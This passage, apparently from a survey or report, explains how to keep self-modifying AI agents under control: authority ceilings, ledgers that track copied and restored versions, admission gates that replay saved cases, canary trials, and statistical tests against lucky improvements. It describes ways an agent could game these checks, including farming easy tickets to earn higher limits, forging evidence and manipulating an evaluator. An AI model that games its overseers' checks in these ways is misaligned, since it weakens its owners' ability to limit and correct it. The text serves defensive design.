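Here *P*′ₜ is the authority the software proposes at time *t*, and *P*ₜ is the authority the agent receives. A good record could raise the agent's authority from 50 to 100 dollars. Proposal B is for 200 dollars, but the formula still gives 100. Only a new grant from the owner can raise it further. She may well study the agent's record before deciding, so the two positions differ mainly over who acts on the record.

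The transition envelope covers changes to the agent itself. The owner's envelope might allow prompt edits but not a switch to another company's model. After such a switch, the monitor suspends the grant before the next refund, even though the limit is still 50 dollars, because the owner approved an agent that ran on a different model. An agent can also need more authority when its task enters a new stage, as when a coding agent finishes testing and starts publishing its code, even if no part of the agent has changed.

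Zhang and Zhang prove that no change to the agent can take its effects outside the ceilings that the user has issued, provided that four conditions hold. Every protected effect must pass through a monitor, and the agent must be unable to alter that monitor. The monitor's description of a request must cover everything the action will do. Any authority that the agent passes to another agent must also stay within a ceiling. The proof is then a short chain:

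actual effects ⊆ requested effects ⊆ active authority ⊆ ceiling

This chain doesn't use the agent's record, so the result holds even if all the evidence is forged. Forged evidence could raise the active limit to at most 100 dollars, an amount the owner accepted when she set the ceiling. The software can therefore use fairly weak evidence, such as test scores, to adjust the limit below the ceiling.

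Describing requests completely may be the hardest condition to meet. If an update made the payment tool add postage to every refund, the monitor would approve 100 dollars and the customer might receive 108. The ceiling has to cover totals as well as single refunds, so a grant can include a budget that limits the number of actions.

The paper contains proofs but no measurements. It gives no general method for choosing a ceiling that is low enough to protect much but high enough not to keep interrupting useful work. The argument that early limits are guesses therefore applies to ceilings too, although the owner can correct a bad guess by issuing a new grant.

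### When earned limits count as security

Suppose the owner wants to promise her bank that the agent cannot pay 100 dollars until it has a good record. Her rule raises the limit from 50 to 75 dollars after 200 tickets without a complaint, and from 75 to 100 after 200 more.

To work out what such a rule guarantees, Zhang and Zhang start from the lowest limit and ask whether anything the agent could do at 50 dollars would produce the evidence for 75. It could pass every difficult ticket to staff and collect 200 easy ones, which would raise its limit to 75 dollars, and then reach 100 the same way. A well-behaved agent might never do this, but a security guarantee has to cover what the agent could do. The owner can therefore promise only that the limit will never exceed 100 dollars, which her ceiling already guarantees.

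The answer changes if the last step also requires the owner's signature or a test by an auditor whom the agent cannot influence. Nothing the agent does at 75 dollars can produce that signature, so the owner can promise a 75-dollar limit until she signs. Zhang and Zhang require an outside premise of this kind before anyone claims a security limit below the ceiling. Without one, the earned limit may still reduce ordinary mistakes, but it protects against an attacker no better than the ceiling does.

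An outside body could supply the premise. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) proposes third-party certificates that state the highest level of autonomy for an agent with a given model, prompts, tools and environment. An agent that rewrites its prompt every week would soon stop matching its certificate. An evaluation gate could also supply the premise, but only if the agent cannot secure a favourable verdict through its own actions.

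Earned limits also tend to rise and stay high, because past evidence does not expire. Zhang and Zhang suggest withdrawing permissions that the agent has not used for some time. This reduces the authority the agent usually holds, but the worst case stays the same because the agent can earn the permissions back as it did before.

### Replacing, copying and restoring an agent

A ceiling on each agent's authority does not limit what several copies can do together. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that may spend 100 units and produces two successors. Each successor passes its own check and inherits the same allowance, so together they can spend 200 units.

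The proposed solution is a ledger that the agents can't control and that tracks authority like money in an account. For example, if the shop's owner allows 1,000 dollars of refunds in total and the agent has paid out 300, it can pay out only 700 more.

A new version that replaces the agent receives at most the remaining 700 dollars. The ledger retires the old version and activates the new one in a single step, so the two can never pay refunds at the same time. If the agent splits into two, the ledger retires the original and divides the 700 dollars between the copies, perhaps 400 and 300.

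The same rule applies when an earlier version is restored. The restored agent has the old files but only the current balance, and any permission the owner has since revoked stays revoked. A hash of the files cannot enforce this alone, because the restored files have the same hash as before. Zhu and Wang therefore give every installed version a new number and record its parent. If the owner revokes an ancestor's authority, all its descendants lose theirs too. The ledger checks the list of revocations before every protected action, so a copy that was offline at the time is refused when it next tries to pay a refund.

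Zhu and Wang tested these rules on 32 cases, of which the system should allow 14 and deny 18. In 24 cases, a change to one of six parts of the agent, such as its code or memory policy, either left its authority alone, narrowed it, widened it or weakened a control. The other eight involved replacement, copying, revocation, rollback and similar events. Zhu and Wang compared their rules with simplified versions of four others:

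| Rule | Correct decisions out of 32 | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Authority lasts as long as the session | 14 | Allowed all 18 violations |
| Any change to the files ends authority | 18 | Denied all 14 legitimate changes |
| Check each new version against a ceiling separately | 29 | Missed copied authority and two violations involving inherited authority |
| Revoke authority along the chain of delegation | 23 | Missed nine violations, including some involving copies and rollbacks |
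| Zhu and Wang's full set of rules | 32 | None |

The third row shows the gap that remains when each version has its own ceiling. The totals depend on which cases the authors chose, so 29 out of 32 does not measure how often the simpler rule would work in practice. The authors also wrote the rules and the expected answers. Because each case came with a label for how the change affected authority, the test could not show whether the system would recognise a disguised increase.

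Zhu and Wang also interrupted a replacement at 16 points while the system was saving it to disk. Each time, the system recovered with exactly one version active. This is good evidence that the software follows its own rules on one machine, though they did not test it across a network.

Two further tests used public self-modifying systems. In one, on the Darwin Gödel Machine, the researchers scripted one edit with the system's own editing tool, restarted the edited copy and confirmed that the ledger rejected the old version. They did not run the system's autonomous search for improvements. The prototype also does not verify who sends it a command, which a deployed system would have to do.

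### When a gate may decide without a person

Changes below the ceiling, such as Proposal A, still need approval. Wang and Qi (2026), in *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, set two conditions for leaving that decision to an automatic gate. The platform must have kept the old version, so that it can undo the change without a new approval. It must also have measured how well its verifier, their word for the evaluator, tells good results from bad ones, and the verifier must meet a set minimum. If either the old version or that measurement is missing, the gate refuses the change and records why, so that a person can take over.

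Wang and Qi argue that neither a good verifier nor easy rollback can make up for weakness in the other. Even a good verifier sometimes approves a bad change, and that mistake could be permanent without the old version. With a poor verifier, easy rollback would only let the agent move from one bad version to another.

They measure a verifier by comparing its verdicts with those of a trusted reference. Plain accuracy can mislead, because a verifier that approves everything is 90% accurate when 90% of the results are good. They use the Matthews correlation instead, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for a verifier that always gives the same answer.

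In one test, a language model judged 80 runs of a simulated airline support agent from τ²-bench, a benchmark for agents that talk to customers and use tools. The reference, which mainly checked the final state of the airline's database, passed 38 runs and failed 42. The model wrongly passed 4 runs and wrongly failed 8, which leaves 30 correct passes and 38 correct failures. Its strength was therefore:

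σ = (30 × 38 − 4 × 8) / √(34 × 38 × 42 × 46) ≈ 0.70

All four wrong passes came from the same task, so the estimate is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.36 to 1.00.

A verifier can also stop working without any sign of trouble. Wang and Qi examined a language model that scored the diversity of training data before their own platform used the data. Its instructions were to lower the score when a few tasks supplied most of the examples. In 9 of 37 configurations, the score stayed the same however unbalanced the data were, and the system reported no error.

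All nine involved the smallest of the three models tested, which was the one in use. That model also ran 33 of the 37 configurations, so the count alone does not show that it was at fault. But on identical data, the two larger models did respond to the imbalance. A simple way to find this problem is to remove the property the verifier should be judging and see whether its score changes.

It is still unclear how strong a verifier needs to be. When Wang and Qi weakened the reference by randomly flipping some of its verdicts, it tended to choose worse changes. With 20 test tasks, the effect was too small to distinguish from chance, and they estimate that a clear answer would take about 220. They recommend that each platform work out its own minimum strength.

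Their results on undoing changes are clearer. After they restored a saved prompt, the agent had the same outcome as before on 95% of tasks, which matched the agreement between two runs of the unchanged agent. They then hid the old prompt and had a model write three replacements meant to undo the change. With these, the agent matched its original outcomes on only 75%, 83% and 90% of tasks, compared with 98% for two runs of the unchanged agent on the same tasks.

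Even a perfect undo leaves some effects in place. Each of three approved changes altered the outcomes of 24% to 28% of 50 tasks while it was in force. Two runs of the unchanged agent differed on 8% of tasks, so the changes affected about 17% of tasks beyond normal variation. Across the three changes, 20 outcomes went from success to failure and 18 from failure to success. The average success rate hardly moved, so a gate based only on that average would have missed most of the altered outcomes.

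Restoring the shop's old prompt would not help customers whom the agent had wrongly refused in the meantime. A canary deployment would reduce the number of customers affected. The two conditions cannot replace a ceiling either, because Proposal B would count as recoverable even though undoing it recovers no money. Wang and Qi say that a platform must track side effects such as refunds separately, at the tool that causes them.

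Their experiments covered only prompt edits on a simulated benchmark. They extended the rule to tools, skills and model weights by reasoning from the definitions. They did not consider agents that try to deceive the verifier.

### Change envelopes in law

Regulators have a similar problem when a product keeps changing after approval. In the United States, the maker of a medical device can submit a predetermined change control plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) along with the device. For devices that use AI, FDA guidance recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, explain how the maker will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application, though changes outside the plan may need one.

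Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act contains a comparable rule for high-risk AI systems that continue to learn after they reach the market. A substantial modification normally requires a new conformity assessment, which checks whether the system meets the Act's requirements. A change does not count as substantial if the provider had already determined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation.

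The two rules differ in who checks the envelope. The FDA itself reviews the plan. Under the AI Act, the providers of many high-risk systems carry out their own conformity assessment, so the company that wants to make the changes may be the only one to have examined the list.

With a similar plan, the shop could list corrections to the refund instructions, with a test and a pass mark, and install Proposal A without asking the owner each time. Proposal B would still need her decision, unless she had included refunds of up to 200 dollars in the plan from the start.

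## Testing a proposed change against the current configuration

Proposal A, which starts the 14-day period for reporting damage at delivery, gives the support agent no new authority, so the shop can decide on it by testing. The new instruction must improve how the agent handles the kind of ticket that prompted it, without worsening how it handles the protected cases, which are tickets it already handles well. An evaluator usually checks both by replay, which means running the candidate configuration on saved tasks and comparing the new results with the old ones.

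An agent's forecast of what its edit will break is a poor substitute for rerunning tasks with the edit in place. In *Agentic Harness Engineering*, Lin and colleagues had an editing agent predict which of 89 tasks each round of edits would fix and which it might break. The agent predicted 51.4% of the fixes but only 11.1% of the breakages. Of the tasks it flagged as at risk, 11.8% broke, about twice the rate expected from random guessing.

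### The admission rule of the Self-Healing Harness

In the preprint *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026) built this test into software that surrounds a working agent. An evaluation service scores each of the agent's turns from 0 to 1 on task completion and coherence. If the scores stay low for too long or drop well below their peak, the service also checks whether the agent chose the right tools and gave them the right inputs. When that check confirms a failure, the system saves the session and posts a notice. The agent can then write a rule for itself, such as "verify the target path before any destructive action", but software that the agent cannot edit decides whether the rule stays.

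To judge a new rule, the system adds it to the rules in force and replays at most three failure cases and two protected cases. For each case *s*ᵢ and each measure *j*, it subtracts the score recorded when it saved the case from the new score:

Δⱼ(*s*ᵢ) = *m*′ⱼ(*s*ᵢ) − *m*ⱼ(*s*ᵢ)

The system accepts the rule if two conditions hold:

- Δₜ(*s*ᵢ) ≥ 0.05 for at least one failure case, where *t* is the measure that the rule is meant to improve
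- Δⱼ(*s*ᵢ) > −0.05 for every replayed case and every measure

At least one failure must improve by 0.05. The change is rejected if any score falls by 0.05 or more, however large the improvement is.

Suppose the shop applies this rule to Proposal A and to a looser version that tells the agent to accept any damage claim if the parcel arrived late. The table shows invented changes in the task-completion score. The other scores stay the same.

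| Replayed ticket | Proposal A | Looser version |
|---|---|---|
| Failure: parcel arrived 16 days after purchase | +0.50 | +0.60 |
| Failure: parcel arrived 20 days after purchase | +0.35 | +0.50 |
| Failure: courier has no delivery date | +0.02 | +0.45 |
| Protected: damage reported two days after delivery | +0.05 | −0.02 |
| Protected: late parcel, claim made two months after delivery and rightly refused | −0.02 | −0.30 |
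| Average change | +0.18 | +0.25 |
| Verdict | Accept | Reject |

Proposal A passes because the scores on two failed cases rise by more than 0.05 and no score falls by 0.05 or more. The looser version improves the failed cases more and has a higher average, so a gate that compared averages would have selected it, but it pays a claim that the agent used to refuse correctly.

The Self-Healing Harness protects less than the shop would probably want. It saves only sessions in which something went wrong, and protects only the measures on which those sessions still scored well. It also compares the candidate's score with an old one instead of rerunning the current configuration, so the difference includes the effects of any other rules it has accepted since it saved the case.

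Tayebati and colleagues assume that the agent is not adversarial. The agent cannot edit the evaluator, the gate, the saved cases or the record of accepted rules. But the design has no defence against an agent that manipulates the evaluator, keeps a behaviour through some other channel or writes a rule that causes harm none of the measures detect. The saved cases also come from the agent's own sessions, so its conduct affects what the gate can test.

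### Repairs that damage something else

The experiment compared the same agent with and without the Self-Healing Harness. It used two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna, and two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each model worked through four sets of tasks, which gave 16 matched pairs of runs. One set came from AppWorld, whose tasks involve everyday apps, one from Terminal-Bench, and two from τ²-bench, on customer service for an airline and a retailer.

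The agents proposed 2,306 rules, and the system accepted 1,244. Replay decided about 800 proposals and rejected 383. Of those 383, 211 (55%) improved the failure that had prompted them but damaged a protected case. The other 172 did not improve the failure. A gate that checked only the original failure would have accepted all 211, about a quarter of the proposals that replay decided.

The true number of harmful repairs could be higher, because a check on two protected cases can easily miss harm. If a candidate spoils 6% of the tickets that used to go well, two randomly chosen protected tickets would reveal this only about 12% of the time. The shop would need 49 such tickets for a 95% chance. Choosing protected cases related to the proposed change might work better, but Tayebati and colleagues did not test that.

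Chance could also have inflated the count. Five cases with four measures each give 20 scores. If each score had an independent 5% chance of dropping by 0.05 through luck, the gate would reject a harmless rule 64% of the time. A measure that counted as protected because of one lucky high score would also tend to fall on replay. The researchers did not repeat the replays to see how often the verdict changed. Their count is good evidence that a gate needs protected cases, but it doesn't show how often repairs do damage.

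Task-completion scores were higher with the Self-Healing Harness in all 16 pairs, by between 0.004 and 0.146, but the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in only two. With GPT-5.6 Terra on AppWorld, the score rose from 0.701 to 0.723, and with Claude Sonnet 5 on the retail tasks, it rose from 0.669 to 0.701. A gain in every pair suggests a real effect, although the pairs are not independent because they share tasks and models.

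These gains may not come from the gate. The agents without the Self-Healing Harness wrote no rules, so the comparison measures the combined effect of the notices, the rules and the gate. Tayebati and colleagues did not test a version in which every proposed rule takes effect immediately, which would have isolated the gate's effect. The whole system cost 1.72 times as much to run. Trials took about twice as long on Terminal-Bench and four to nine times as long on the other tasks, mainly because the agent waited for its scores after each turn.

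In *AgentDevel*, a single-author preprint, Zhang (2026) compared results with and without the gate. The gate counts the tasks that a proposed change fixes and breaks, and accepts the change only if it breaks few. In one round, it rejected a change that fixed 42 tasks and broke 28, despite the net gain of 14. On WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, removing the gate raised the breakage rate from 3.1% to 14.8%, but the final score on unseen tasks was 35.0% without the gate and 34.2% with it. The gate made the agent more consistent from one version to the next but did not raise its average score.

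### How strict the second condition should be

An agent that does something forbidden in one run out of five has an 80% chance of passing a test with a single run. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) therefore counts a test case as passed only if all of three to five repeated runs succeed. With five runs, the same agent would pass 33% of the time. The method also adds a case after each production incident and never drops a failing case to let a new version through. Experts can still retire a case after review, for instance if a shop changes its refund policy.

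Requiring more cases, more runs and no failures would also block many good changes. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured this on simulated trading tasks. It compared an open acceptance rule with one that required improvement and checked for regressions, then tested all the candidates on unseen tasks. The stricter rule halved the rate of harmful updates, from 12.4% to 6.2%, but raised the rate of missed improvements from 0% to 16.5%. It reduced harm mainly by accepting fewer updates, and was no better at predicting which candidates would do well on the unseen tasks. Even so, the agents under the stricter rule ended up performing better on new tasks.

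A gate can be stricter where failures would do more harm. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* requires a 100% pass rate for rules on safety and authority, but allows a lower threshold, such as 95%, for ordinary behaviour. The shop could reject any candidate that reveals a customer's address even once, but tolerate an occasional clumsy reply.

### When replay is impossible

Replaying a Terminal-Bench task would mean rebuilding its whole computing environment, so the Self-Healing Harness uses a forward trial there. It puts the rule into force and counts how many of the next three sessions show the same kind of failure. If *p*₀ is the earlier failure rate and *p̂* the rate during the trial, the system accepts the rule when

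*p̂* = 0 or *p̂* ≤ *p*₀ − 0.05

The forward trial is a much weaker test. Its three sessions involve different tasks from the earlier ones, so an easy run of tasks can make a useless rule look good. When the system has no earlier record, it sets *p*₀ to 1, so one clean session out of three is enough to pass. If a failure occurs in half of all sessions, a rule that does nothing to prevent it would pass 87.5% of the time. The trial also has no protected cases, so it cannot detect damage elsewhere.

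On Terminal-Bench, the system's gate accepted all 70 proposed rules. The experiment's largest gain, 0.146 with Claude Haiku 4.5, came from this benchmark, but with only ten tasks, the interval for that gain runs from −0.28 to +0.52.

Forward trials were also common elsewhere because the system uses them when replay gives no clear answer. On the airline tasks, a mistake in the settings cut many replays short. According to Tayebati and colleagues, forward trials decided every proposal that replay did not, which comes to about 1,500 of the 2,306. By the same count, more than 800 of the 1,244 accepted rules never passed a test on protected cases.

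### Approved rules that add up to a worse agent

Testing rules one at a time can miss the effect of having many of them. With GPT-5.6 Luna on AppWorld, the advantage over the unmodified agent shrank as rules accumulated:

| Quarter of the run | Advantage in task-completion score |
|---|---|
| First | +0.017 |
| Second | +0.009 |
| Third | +0.006 |
| Fourth | −0.016 |

The study set no limit on the number of active rules, which averaged 13 in the first quarter and 70 in the last. The rules may have conflicted, or the agent may have had too much text to take in. The data can't be used to distinguish between these explanations.

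This was the only clear decline among the five configurations that the researchers tracked over time. Its *p*-value was 0.02, and five independent tests would produce at least one result that extreme by chance about 10% of the time. GPT-5.6 Terra went from 10 rules to 47 on the same benchmark and kept an advantage in every quarter. Accumulation is a plausible danger, but one experiment is not enough to show how common it is.

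The Self-Healing Harness has a second check for this problem. It replays all the saved cases with every active rule in force, and fails the whole set if any score has dropped by 0.05 or more. Tayebati and colleagues explain that this check could not have caught the decline because it covers only saved failures, while the decline was a small average loss across all the tasks. Replay may also fail to reproduce how a live agent searches a long list of rules.

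Small permitted losses can add up as well. If each new version may score 0.04 below the last on a protected skill, ten acceptances could cost 0.40. Lonkar avoids this by comparing every candidate with the same fixed reference version. When the organisation replaces the reference, the new one must pass a "bridge test" against the old one. If ε is the loss allowed against the current reference and ρ₁, ρ₂ and so on are the losses allowed at each replacement, the total loss since the original reference is at most

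ε + ρ₁ + ρ₂ + …

With a margin of 0.05 and three replacements at 0.02 each, the bound is 0.11. The bound can fail with a small probability that the organisation sets in advance. It holds only for the skills the organisation measures, and only while the measures and the mix of tasks stay the same.

The shop could also treat deleting rules as a proposed change. Every few months, the evaluator would compare the current rules with a shorter set and adopt the shorter set if it did no worse on the protected tickets.

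### Trials on live work

Replay shows how a candidate handles old tasks, but not new kinds of request, heavy traffic or tools that have changed since. A trial on live work can reveal problems with these. Under provisional activation, the candidate takes effect before the gate makes its final decision. The forward trial is one example, since the system can only observe a rule's effect on new sessions while the rule is active.

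Provisional activation can also show whether the approved change reached the running agent. Zhang and colleagues describe a case from AgentEvolver in which a revised prompt had entered the system but the agent's behaviour did not reflect it, a fault that reviewing the prompt file alone would not have found. The system withdrew that version and later kept a corrected one.

The disadvantage is that real users use a version that nobody has fully approved. A canary deployment limits how many users do. The system described in *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) sends 1% to 5% of traffic to a new version while staff watch customer satisfaction, error rates and how often the agent passes a conversation to a person. Lonkar lists other possible limits, including which customers the new version serves, which tools and data it can use, how many tool calls it may make and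 how much it can spend.

A small canary trial mostly finds frequent faults. If the shop gets 300 refund disputes a month and sends 5% of them to the candidate, the trial covers 15. A fault that affects one dispute in ten has a 79% chance of appearing at least once, but a fault that affects one in a hundred has only a 14% chance. Staff would also have to recognise the fault, and a customer who was wrongly refused a refund may never complain.

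As in the offline test, the candidate must stay frozen, or the results will come from a mixture of versions. Suppose it handles 12 disputes well, rewrites its instruction and then handles three more well. Only three of the 15 good results come from the version that would take effect. Lonkar would treat the rewritten version as a new candidate. Staying frozen is awkward for an agent that writes notes as it works. The shop could stop the candidate from saving general rules during the trial, or keep those rules separate for later review.

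The shop should also decide beforehand what would end the trial and who can end it. Otherwise staff may extend a disappointing trial until the numbers improve. If they check the running total repeatedly, they need statistics designed for repeated checks.

Some agents cannot be tested with a canary. *MOSS* (2026) works with agents that each serve one user and keep that user's sessions, memory and passwords, so there is no traffic to divide. It runs the candidate on a batch of tasks in isolation and then replaces the whole program. The isolated test lacks the user's data and real requests, so a candidate can pass it and still do worse in use. MOSS therefore depends on being able to restore the old version.

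### What rollback can restore

Restoring an earlier configuration takes more than an old copy of the prompt. Lonkar lists the memory format, tool versions, request routing and any steps needed to convert data back. If Proposal A came with a new way of storing delivery dates, the old agent might not be able to read tickets saved during the trial. The shop should practise the rollback before it needs it and keep a separate record of the last version known to work, as MOSS does, so that a mistaken request cannot return the system to a faulty version.

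MOSS carries the user's memory over unchanged when it installs a new version, so that the user doesn't have to start again with an agent that knows nothing about them. If a rollback also leaves the memory unchanged, the restored agent will read any notes the faulty version wrote there. Restoring an old snapshot of the memory would remove those notes, but it would also delete everything useful the agent had learned since.

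Rollback cannot reverse what the agent has done outside its own files. The shop can sometimes compensate people, for example by paying customers whom the candidate wrongly refused, but only if it recorded which version handled each ticket. It cannot undo a disclosure, such as sending a customer's address to a stranger. Lonkar recommends identifying actions that can't be undone before the trial starts and putting stricter controls on them. The shop could require staff approval for every message that contains personal data, or run the candidate in shadow mode, where it drafts replies to real tickets but sends none of them.

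## Deciding on many proposals without being misled by chance

A support agent that edits its own instructions may propose hundreds of changes in a year. Every test involves some luck, so even a strict gate will occasionally pass a useless change, and more of these will get through as the number of proposals grows. The common rule of keeping any change that raises the score is especially vulnerable to this.

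### The best of ten equal candidates

Suppose the agent writes ten new versions of its refund instruction and runs each on 100 difficult tickets. None of them improves on the current version. All eleven handle half of such tickets correctly. A score based on 100 tickets typically misses the true rate by √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points. The highest of ten independent draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the middle, so the best-looking version will on average score

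50 + 1.54 × 5 ≈ 57.7%

The shop's apparent gain of 7.7 points comes entirely from luck. The current version's score also depends on luck, but at least one of the new versions will beat it about nine times in ten.

| Equally good candidates | Apparent gain of the best, 100 tickets | Apparent gain of the best, 400 tickets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 5.1 points | 2.6 points |
| 10 | 7.7 points | 3.8 points |
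| 100 | 12.5 points | 6.3 points |

Halving the false gain takes four times as many tickets. Adding candidates raises the false gain slowly, but an agent can write a hundred candidates in an afternoon, while tickets with a known right answer are scarce.

These figures assume that chance affects each version independently. In practice, two versions of one instruction give the same answer on most tickets, and the chance error they share cancels when the gate compares them ticket by ticket. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured this for language models that rewrite their own instructions. With the measured amount of disagreement, the observed difference on 100 tickets would typically be wrong by 1.7 to 4.5 points, compared with 7.1 points for two unrelated versions that each succeed half the time.

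Real candidates also differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is genuine. Hu and Tang adapt a standard result to estimate the rest. If σ is the spread of the measured scores, *h*² the share of σ² that comes from real differences, and κ the expected maximum (1.54 for ten candidates), the winner's score overstates its quality on average by

(1 − *h*²) σ κ

Suppose real differences and luck each contribute a standard deviation of 5 points. Then σ, the standard deviation of the measured scores, is 7.1, and *h*², the share of their variance that comes from real differences, is one half. The winner looks 10.9 points better than the average candidate but is really only 5.4 points better.

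The overstatement grows when most proposals are harmful, because a harmful change passes only if its measured score is too high by chance. A change that makes the agent 5 points worse, measured with a typical error of 5 points, still looks like an improvement 16% of the time. In those cases its score is 7.6 points too high on average, so the gate records an average gain of 2.6 points instead of a loss of 5.

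### Reusing one test set

If a version won partly by luck, its score stays inflated for as long as the gate uses the same tickets. The agent builds its next proposals on that version, and the gate again picks whichever does best on those tickets. If the agent also sees which tickets failed, it can write instructions that fit them. The score can then keep rising without any improvement in the service.

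Hu and Tang let models from the Qwen family rewrite their instructions for 20 rounds. In each round, the model wrote four candidates, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current instruction on a fixed test set. They also scored instructions on 600 held-out items. With a test set of 16 items, the current instruction's test score exceeded its held-out score by an average of 7.6 points in the first three rounds and 13.6 points in the second half of the run. With 256 items, the average excess was 0.0 points in the first three rounds and 1.7 points in the second half.

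*Evidence-Gated Research* (Guo, 2026) uses a simulation to isolate the effect of reusing test data. None of the simulated changes met the standard for a real improvement, so every pass was an error. Changes that were frozen before the test passed 0.05% of the time. When the search tried 64 variants on the test data, chose the best and tested it on the same data, 3.8% passed, about 73 times as many. When the same search was followed by a final test on new data, the rate fell back to 0.06%, so the wide search itself did little harm.

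Coding agents often reuse their test cases when nobody tells them otherwise. In *Compiled Agency*, Huang and Xiao (2026) had such agents write programs to play a game in which each numbered seed produces a different dungeon. The agents were improving a program rather than their own configurations, but they faced the same choice of what evidence to rely on. In 65 of the 91 sessions that the agent chose to end, its last check of the finished program covered only dungeons it had already used.

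The researchers then tested whether new cases would lead to better programs. They paused sessions partway through and continued each in two copies. One copy kept the validation dungeons it had been reusing, and the other received new ones of the same kind. Nothing showed the agent which set it had. Both finished programs played 80 hidden dungeons.

With Claude Fable 5, the copy with new dungeons did better in all nine pairs that finished, by 12.4 points on average (95% interval 4.6 to 20.1). If the three pairs that did not finish had all gone the other way, nine wins out of twelve would be fairly weak evidence, since chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 15% of the time.

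A replication with Claude Opus 5 completed all twelve pairs and found no clear effect. At least half of its programs already cleared all 80 dungeons at the time of the split, so new tests could reveal little more. The two pairs that started well below that level moved in opposite directions. Claude Sonnet 5 also showed no clear effect in eight pairs, and in three copies of each kind the agent never used the validation dungeons. Huang and Xiao suggest that new cases help only when the program can still improve and the agent runs the tests. This explanation fits the results, but they proposed it after seeing the data, and the positive finding comes from one model and one game.

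In a small comparison by Hu and Tang, however, drawing new test items every round gave worse results than reusing the same ones. Over three runs with new items, the loop accepted 33 changes instead of 16, a larger share of them were harmful (39% against 25%), and the real gain was smaller (14.4 points against 21.3). A possible reason is that on a reused test set, a current configuration that scored well by luck keeps its inflated score, which later candidates have to beat. New items remove that extra hurdle, so if the rule accepts any rise, a candidate can pass by luck in every round. The comparison is not conclusive, because it had only three runs on each side and the runs with new items also produced fewer valid candidates, but it suggests that new test data should come with a stricter rule.

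### Betting on each disagreement

The gate could require a statistically significant gain, but an ordinary significance test assumes that the evaluator fixes the number of cases in advance and checks the result once. If the evaluator instead checks at ten evenly spaced points and stops at the first result significant at the 5% level, it will pass a useless change nearly one time in five.

*PACE* proposes a test that remains valid however often the evaluator looks. The evaluator runs the incumbent and the candidate on the same tickets, and ignores every ticket that both get right or both get wrong. On the tickets that remain, a candidate that is no better should win at most half the time. The evaluator starts with an imaginary wealth *E* of 1 and bets a fixed fraction λ of it on the candidate at each disagreement:

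- if the candidate is right, *E* becomes *E* × (1 + λ)
- if the incumbent is right, *E* becomes *E* × (1 − λ)

The evaluator accepts the candidate as soon as *E* reaches 1/α, where α is the largest acceptable chance of passing a useless change. It rejects the candidate if the tickets run out first. The paper uses λ = 0.5 and α = 0.05, so a win multiplies *E* by 1.5, a loss halves it, and the candidate passes when *E* reaches 20.

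Suppose Proposal A, the new rule on damage reports, wins the first two disagreements and loses the third. Its wealth goes from 1 to 1.5, then 2.25, then 1.125. Eight wins in a row would have been enough, since 1.5⁸ is about 25.6. With one loss, it needs ten wins in total.

The guarantee holds because, if the candidate is no better than the incumbent, each bet is fair or unfavourable, so no stopping rule can raise the expected wealth above 1. If the wealth had more than a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, stopping there would give an expected wealth above 1, which is impossible. The evaluator can therefore check the wealth after every ticket without raising the error rate above 5%.

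This reasoning requires every disagreement to be new evidence. Ten tickets from one customer may all turn out the same way for the same reason. In a simulation by Guo with groups of strongly related observations, a betting test that counted each observation separately passed a useless change 73% of the time. When the test combined each group into one observation, the rate was 1.3%.

The size of the bet determines which improvements the gate can detect. With λ = 0.5, wealth tends to shrink unless the candidate wins more than about 63% of the disagreements. Suppose a new instruction disagrees with the old one on a fifth of tickets and wins 60% of those, a real gain of 4 percentage points. With λ = 0.5, the gate would usually reject it, and more tickets would not help. With λ = 0.2, wealth would grow, but reaching 20 would typically take about 150 disagreements, or 750 tickets.

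The experiments in *PACE* used small Qwen models with up to 3 billion parameters, mostly on school mathematics problems, and reused the same 40 test problems. In one set of runs, the researcher planted a harmful instruction in the prompt, so that removing it was a large, known improvement among many useless edits. The betting gate accepted only that improvement. The keep-if-better rule also found it, but 30% to 42% of the changes it accepted showed no gain on 120 separate problems. With the larger model, the final score rose by an average of 74 points under the betting gate, with little variation between runs, and by an average of 54 points under the keep-if-better rule, with wide variation.

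In other runs, no large improvement was available, and the models' answers varied randomly. The simple rule still accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, and the weakest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy. The betting gate accepted fewer than one change per run.

An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of problems did about as well as the betting test in both sets of runs, so most of the benefit came from testing each gain against chance, with either test. The betting test's advantage is that it can stop early, and it used about 18% fewer evaluations than the keep-if-better rule. With a milder planted instruction, the betting gate gained 14 points and the keep-if-better rule gained 18.

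### An error budget for the whole run

A 5% error limit for each candidate still lets errors add up over a run. If the agent submits 100 useless changes, the gate may pass up to five of them on average. Guo simulated runs of 500 useless proposals, each judged by a test that was valid on its own, and at least one proposal was adopted in 99.9% of the runs. *PACE* argues that correcting for the number of proposals is unnecessary, because in its experiments the correction sometimes caused the gate to miss the real improvement. But those runs were short, and an agent that keeps proposing changes for a year is closer to Guo's case.

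Guo's gate divides one error budget among all proposals. It uses an existing method called e-LOND, which accepts proposal number *t* only if the evidence reaches

1 / (α γₜ (*R* + 1))

Here γₜ is the share of the budget set aside for that proposal, and *R* is the number of changes accepted so far. The shares add up to at most 1 even if the proposals never end. The rule keeps the expected proportion of false improvements among the accepted changes below α.

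γₜ can be set to 6/(π²*t*²). With α = 0.05, the first proposal then needs a wealth of about 33, or nine straight wins at λ = 0.5. The tenth needs 3,290, or 20 straight wins, if the gate has accepted nothing before it. If the gate has accepted three changes, the tenth needs about 820, or 17 straight wins. Other ways of dividing the budget waste less of it. In one of Guo's comparisons, e-LOND found 62% of the real improvements and a newer method found 89%, and both reported hardly any false ones.

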